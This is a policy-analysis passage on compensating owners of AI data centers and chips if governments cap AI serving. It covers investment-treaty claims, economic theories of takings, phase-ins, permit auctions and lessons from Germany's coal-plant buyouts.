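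US investors are better off in western Europe, even though they have no treaty there, because they can use the First Protocol just as a local company can. European companies investing in other EU countries can no longer bring claims under investment treaties. RWE tried to use the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, against the Dutch coal ban. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), a letter to parliament, explains that Germany's highest civil court held in July 2023 that EU law left no valid basis for such an arbitration. Mealey's *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that the €1.4 billion case then ended. The treaty would not have helped data-center owners much anyway, though it might protect a power plant that supplies them.

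Britain has more than 80 investment treaties, according to Financier Worldwide's *Geopolitics, the UK and investor-state arbitration*. In November 2025 it was defending two claims, one of them from the backers of a planned coal mine in Cumbria. An Emirati fund that owned a British data center could bring a similar claim over a serving limit.

The United States and China have no treaty that lets investors from one country take the other to arbitration. The two governments started negotiating one in 2008, but the talks stalled in early 2017. If these two countries led a limit on AI serving, investors from one therefore could not bring a treaty claim against the other.

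The United States faces little risk of treaty claims from foreign investors. Most of its data centers belong to American companies, and some of the biggest foreign backers, such as SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi, come from countries without a suitable treaty. CDPQ, the Quebec pension manager that lent to CoreWeave, could have sued under the old North American trade agreement, but Canadian investors lost the right to bring new claims in 2023. Singaporean and South Korean investors can still sue under their countries' trade agreements with the United States.

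### Could the agreement itself block claims?

Countries can change the treaties they make. An agreement on AI could state that older investment treaties do not apply to measures that carry it out, and the later agreement would normally prevail between its members. Countries have taken similar steps before. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, let its members keep tobacco rules out of arbitration. In 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves. They also cancelled the sunset clauses, which typically protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years after a treaty ends.

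Members could instead keep the treaties and declare that a serving limit is not an expropriation. The United States, Canada and Mexico issued a binding interpretation of their investment rules in 2001, during the Methanex case, and it narrowed what the company could claim. A tribunal would see a declaration made before any dispute as fairer than one made during a case.

Neither method works against investors from countries that stay out of the agreement. If Britain joined and the Emirates did not, an Emirati fund could still sue Britain under the two countries' 1992 treaty. An American company could try to do the same through an Emirati subsidiary set up early enough. A binding resolution of the United Nations Security Council could close much of this gap, because duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties. China and the United States could each veto it, but they would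 have little reason to if they were leading the agreement.

Governments could also send all claims to one commission with a fixed budget. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission received claims for about $352 billion and awarded $52 billion, or 15%, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. An AI commission would need its own source of money, perhaps permit auctions. With $200 billion of valid claims and $50 billion to spend, it could pay 25% of each claim, and owners would avoid years of separate lawsuits.

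An agreement that barred treaty arbitration would still leave owners with their rights under national constitutions and the First Protocol. European judges would probably consider what owners received in exchange. A government could more easily show that it had struck a fair balance if a commission paid part of the loss than if the agreement blocked every claim and offered nothing.

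## Should governments compensate investors, and could a limit be designed to strand less?

Some economists think governments should usually pay nothing when a new rule makes an investment less valuable, and by their standards a commission that paid a quarter of each claim would be generous. In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) studied owners whose land the government might take for a public project. They found that if the choice of land doesn't depend on what the owners have built, paying nothing is efficient. Paying in full is not, because an owner who expects full payment has no reason to avoid building on land the government might take.

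Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, applies similar reasoning to nearly every change in the law. Investors already bear the risk that a new technology will ruin them, and the risk of a new law is much the same. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares legal risk with flood risk. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains.

Suppose a data center costs $1 billion. It will be worth $1.2 billion if governments never limit serving and $400 million if they do, and the chance of a limit is 30%. Its expected value is $960 million, so the company should not build it. If the government promises to cover the $800 million loss, the company can count on $1.2 billion either way, so it builds. Taxpayers then face an expected cost of $240 million. Even a promise to cover a fifth of the loss would change the decision.

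Compensation distorts investment when the payment grows with the amount invested. Miceli and Segerson (2007) explain in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation* that a lump sum avoids this. A government could come close to a lump sum by paying only for chips that companies owned before talks on a limit began, though companies might then expect similar compensation next time.

*Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) finds instead that compensation has no effect on investment, but its model has the landowners themselves authorize the government to acquire land. Chip owners would not set the limit, and they would pay only a small part of the taxes that funded their compensation.

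### Did investors have fair warning?

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded xAI the same year. The largest American companies spent $0.9 trillion between January 2025 and September 2026, after both documents were published. On Kaplow's reasoning, this is a strong case for paying no compensation, because a company that expects a product to turn out dangerous should invest less in making it.

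Kaplow even favors applying some rules retroactively, if a product was harmful all along. That would go too far for most AI serving, because a chip that answered routine questions in 2026 probably did little harm, and the main worry is about more capable models. If a product becomes harmful only because circumstances change, Kaplow thinks a rule need only take effect when the harm would begin.

The warnings are also limited evidence against investors. They were mostly about superintelligence and training, so an investor could have believed them and still expected ordinary serving to stay legal. Governments heard the same warnings, and the US government urged companies to build anyway. Many of the people who would lose money, such as pension savers and electricity customers in Ohio, had no say in what the companies built.

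Paying less to companies whose leaders had warned of dangers would be a mistake, because executives would learn to keep quiet about them. A cutoff date that applied to every company would avoid this.

### Reasons to pay anyway

A government that doesn't have to compensate investors may pass careless laws, since others bear the cost. Blume and colleagues accept that compensation may be necessary if officials ignore costs outside their own budget. Kaplow replies that the benefits of a law don't appear in the budget either. A worldwide freeze could strand $0.26–0.69 trillion by the estimates above, and the treasury would receive no revenue for any disaster the freeze prevented. A government that had to cover the whole loss might therefore reject a limit that was well worth having. The investors who stood to lose the most could also lobby, so politicians would be unlikely to overlook their losses.

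Compensation can also spread losses more fairly. Kaplow points out that shareholders of large companies can protect themselves by owning many stocks. Some would also own shares in the companies that gained from higher serving prices. But Masur and Nash (2010) identify a gap in private insurance against changes in the law, which strengthens the case for public relief. A household that pays for an unused power line can't sell its share of the risk, so fairness is a better argument for helping ratepayers than for compensating Meta.

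Miceli and Segerson mention "demoralization costs", the harm that follows when people see owners go uncompensated. For example, investors might stop trusting the government. That worry is reasonable if officials seize property whenever they need money, but it is weaker for a safety rule, which is supposed to discourage some investments.

Compensation may also persuade companies that could otherwise block a limit to accept it. Kaplow objects that politicians may compensate only the influential losers, and that the prospect of compensation gives companies more reason to lobby for favors. Governments may also need less consent from the industry than they think. Wenger, in *Continuations*, expects nearly everyone outside technology to welcome a slowdown, and calls opposition to more data centers one of the few things the American left and right agree on.

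Investors can come to expect compensation. Sen and von Schickfus (2019), in *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, tracked the share prices of three German electricity companies in 2015. The government first proposed a levy on old, polluting power plants, aimed at those burning lignite (brown coal). Share prices hardly reacted to the levy, or to the plan that replaced it, which would pay owners to take 2.7 gigawatts of lignite plants out of the market. They fell only when it emerged that the payments might break EU rules on state aid. Investors may have doubted that the original levy would pass, but they evidently didn't expect to bear the loss.

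### Advance notice and the rush to build

Advance notice of a limit gives owners time to recover some of their investment and cancel orders. It also discourages new purchases, provided the limit will cover every chip. An H100 costs $2.45 an hour to own if it is used for five years. If its owner could use it for only two years, it would have to earn about $6.13 an hour, after running costs, to recover the same investment.

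The incentive reverses if the law exempts chips installed before it takes effect. If scarcity then raised rents as much as in the earlier example of a 40% cut with a demand elasticity of 1, each exempt chip would earn $4.42 an hour after running costs. That is about $17,000 a year more than the cost of owning it, so companies would rush to install as many as they could. Kaplow warns of this problem in general terms, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI chips. Since chip factories were already the tightest constraint in 2026, a rush might raise chip prices more than it raised the number installed, which would benefit Nvidia.

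A cutoff date for compensation set on or before the day governments announce talks, like the one FERC set for utilities' exit charges, would prevent most of the rush to invest before the limit.

Grandfathering means exempting existing assets from a new rule. Shavell (2008) argues that it is sometimes desirable because adjusting to a new rule is costly, and because the new rule's benefits are limited to what it adds beyond compliance with the old one. For example, switching off chips may add little safety if they already run in monitored data centers under strict security rules.

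For the same amount of relief, Kaplow generally prefers cash to grandfathering, and grandfathering to delay, because cash lets the government stop the harmful activity at once. Grandfathering lets existing owners continue, and delay also lets new ones start. Kaplow also thinks an immediate limit at 90% of the ideal strength would often do more good than a delayed limit at full strength, because the last 10% usually adds the least benefit. That may not be true of AI if the danger begins at a level of activity that the weaker limit would still allow.

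### A phase-in at the pace of chip retirement

If AI chips last five years, companies could cut very little capacity before 2029 just by not replacing chips that wear out, because most of their chips are new. On the hyperscaler spending figures used earlier, about 63% of the capacity in place at the end of 2026 arrived that year, 25% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, ignoring the small amount that was older. If a company had instead bought the same number of chips every year, a fifth would wear out each year, and it could meet a 40% cut within two years by not replacing them.

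The table shows a cut from 100 units of serving capacity to 60, starting in January 2027. It assumes that the ceiling falls evenly over the phase-in, owners install no new chips, and every chip retires after five years. An idle unit-year is one unit sitting idle for a year.

| Length of phase-in | Retired by the end, if ages were even | Retired by the end, actual ages | Most units idle at once | Total idle unit-years |
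|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 40 | 131 |
| Two years | 40% | 0 | 40 | 91 |
| Three years | 60% | 11% | 29 | 71 |
| Five years | 100% | 100% | 16 | 35 |

A two-year phase-in reduces the idle time by about 30%, and a five-year one by almost three-quarters. But every idle unit-year that a phase-in avoids is a unit-year of serving that an immediate limit would have prevented. That may be acceptable if governments want to stop AI from growing too fast, but it defeats the purpose if they fear that existing models could cause a catastrophe next year.

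Chips on order are a bigger problem. The companies' commitments would add 120 to 290 units by the end of 2028, and a falling ceiling leaves no room for them. Companies could use them all only if governments let serving more than double before reducing it. Governments could strand less investment by helping companies cancel or postpone orders, though the chipmakers would then bear some of the loss.

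Owners may keep chips running longer than five years, as CoreWeave plans to do with its A100s, and a limit would make old chips more valuable. A phase-in that relied on chips wearing out might therefore take much longer than planned. The law could instead give each chip an expiry date based on when its owner bought it, much as Congress set retirement dates for single-hull oil barges.

### Free or auctioned permits

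Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable permits for AI serving. In their model, a company balances better performance against the cost of computing. The number of operations it runs is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where a is the running cost per operation, b is the price of a permit for one operation, and k measures how quickly performance improves with more computing. If k is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as running the operation, the company runs half as many operations as it would without permits.

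The formula does not include the number of permits the company receives for free. A company that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it, so using a permit costs the company b whether it bought the permit or received it for free. A government can therefore choose who gets the value of the permits without changing how much each company serves.

That result depends on a fixed number of free permits, but Bornstein and Bedi would distribute them in proportion to each company's operations, multiplied by a benchmark for power use. A company could then get more permits by running more operations, and the regulator would have to shrink everyone's allocation to keep the total fixed. Basing permits on use before the cutoff date would avoid this.

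Bornstein and Bedi want free permits because companies might otherwise move abroad, a concern that would matter less under a worldwide limit. They also measure permits in electric power because their aims include lower emissions. Power is only a loose measure of serving, so a limit meant for safety should probably count operations instead. They would also let companies save permits for later years, but a safety limit should restrict this because companies could use several years' worth at once.

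Europe's carbon market shows that companies can profit from free permits. Companies in the EU need a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, and governments gave many permits away. Öko-Institut's *Windfall profits of German electricity producers* (2008) explains that power companies included the market price of permits in their electricity prices even though they had received most of their permits for free.

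De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep (2021) estimate in *Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* that 15 industrial sectors in 19 countries also profited, gaining between €30 billion and just over €50 billion in 12 years. Of this, €26–46 billion came from charging customers for permits the firms had received free, about €3 billion from using cheaper international credits, and €1.6 billion from surplus permits. Steelmakers gained the most. Airlines had to buy some of their permits and lost about €150 million.

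The study was for Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group. Its largest figure depends on estimates of how much of the cost companies passed on to customers. But de Bruyn and colleagues subtracted the profits that companies lost when higher prices drove customers away, and their total leaves out power plants.

AI companies could avoid a loss without getting all of the permits for free. In the earlier example, 100 H100s earn $245 an hour before a 40% cut. If a chip without a permit keeps 40% of its value in other uses, the owners lose $147 an hour before counting the value of any permits.

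| Elasticity of demand | Hourly value of all 60 permits | Free share that would cover owners' loss | Left for the government to auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $403 | 36% | $256 |
| 1 | $206 | 71% | $59 |
| 2 | $140 | Over 100% | 0 |

Giving owners all the permits for free would overcompensate them by a wide margin if demand responds little to price, but would leave them slightly worse off if it responds strongly. Since nobody knows the elasticity well, a government could start with free permits and auction a larger share as it learned their value. Kaplow would treat gains and losses alike, so a government that compensated the losers should also consider taxing the winners.

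If companies could trade permits, the permits would go to the chips that earn the most per operation, so less value would be stranded. Trading could also let one company gather enough permits to run an enormous system, the danger Aguirre worries about. A cap on the number of permits any company could hold would reduce that risk.

Plan A would sell tradable permits to build computing power and robots, and pay the revenue to citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital that funds a basic income, and notes that the permits would be harder to evade because companies would pay before building. Selling permits in advance also strands less capital, since a company that loses the auction can still decide not to build, but it doesn't help a company that has already bought its chips.

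### Paying owners to close

Germany held auctions in which coal plant owners bid the payment they would accept to close. The government chose winners partly by how much carbon dioxide each euro would save. In the first round, owners of 4,788 megawatts won about €317 million, or €66,259 per megawatt on average, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Competition kept the average well below the legal maximum of €165,000 per megawatt.

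Later rounds attracted fewer bids. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that the regulator sought 2,481 megawatts, received bids for only 2,133, and accepted them all at an average of €102,799. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) reports that bids in the last round covered only about half the target, so the regulator, without compensating its owner, ordered a 780-megawatt plant to stop burning coal. Seven rounds removed about 10.7 gigawatts, and the regulator ordered plants totaling another 1.4 gigawatts to stop without compensation. From 2027, it will close the oldest remaining plants without paying their owners.

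Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) covers the first five auction rounds, which removed 10 gigawatts of capacity at about €70,000 per megawatt. The researchers think auctions could be the cheapest way to close coal plants. But the auctions closed some newer, more efficient plants while older ones stayed open. Winners of the first round had to leave the market within a month, which probably suited owners who had planned to close anyway.

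AI computing would cost far more to buy out than German coal plants did. At the two-year-old campus described earlier, idling 400 megawatts would strand $5.2–8.5 billion, or $13–21 million per megawatt, even if the owner could still use the chips for training. The coal plants were cheap partly because they had poor prospects, whereas AI chips were in short supply in 2026. Five hyperscalers also own most of the world's AI computing, so a government would receive few competing bids.

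The threat of unpaid closure is probably the most useful part of the German design. An owner who expects to run a chip for five more years will want about five years of profit to shut it down now, but should accept about two if they expect an unpaid shutdown order in two years.

Governments could also buy only the idle chips. In the low case for a worldwide freeze, owners would have $0.43 trillion of idle capital, worth about $0.17 trillion in other uses. Buying it all for $0.17 trillion would support the resale market but not cover the owners' loss. Paying the full $0.43 trillion would also compensate them for that loss of $0.26 trillion. Either way, governments could keep the hardware from prohibited uses, but they would have far more chips than public research needs, and most would wear out within a few years.

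### Who pays under each design

| Design | Owners' losses | Effect on the purpose of the limit | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate limit, auctioned permits | Largest | Full effect at once | Shareholders, lenders and AI users |
| Immediate limit, free permits | Much smaller, possibly a gain | Full effect at once | AI users |
| Phase-in over two to five years | Smaller the longer it lasts | Weaker until it ends | Shareholders and lenders at first, AI users increasingly |
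| Exemption for existing chips | Small, except on orders | Little cut until chips retire | AI users and owners of chips on order |
| Buyout of working chips | Covered by the payment | Full effect if enough owners sell | Taxpayers, and AI users through higher prices |
| Purchase of idle chips | Depends on the price paid | Keeps chips from prohibited uses | Taxpayers |

AI users pay higher prices whether the government auctions permits or gives them away. The government could spend auction revenue on the people with the best claim to help, such as electricity customers left paying for unused power lines. Chip owners, including some who warned of the danger and built anyway, keep that money if the permits are free.

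A mixed design could give owners all the permits for free in the first year, based on the chips they had before the cutoff date, and 20 percentage points fewer each year after that. Over five years, owners would receive an average of 60% of the permits for free. If incomes and permit prices stayed as in the example above, this would cover about 84% of their loss at an elasticity of 1 and 57% at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, the free permits would be worth much more than the loss, and the government would have reason to move to auctions sooner.
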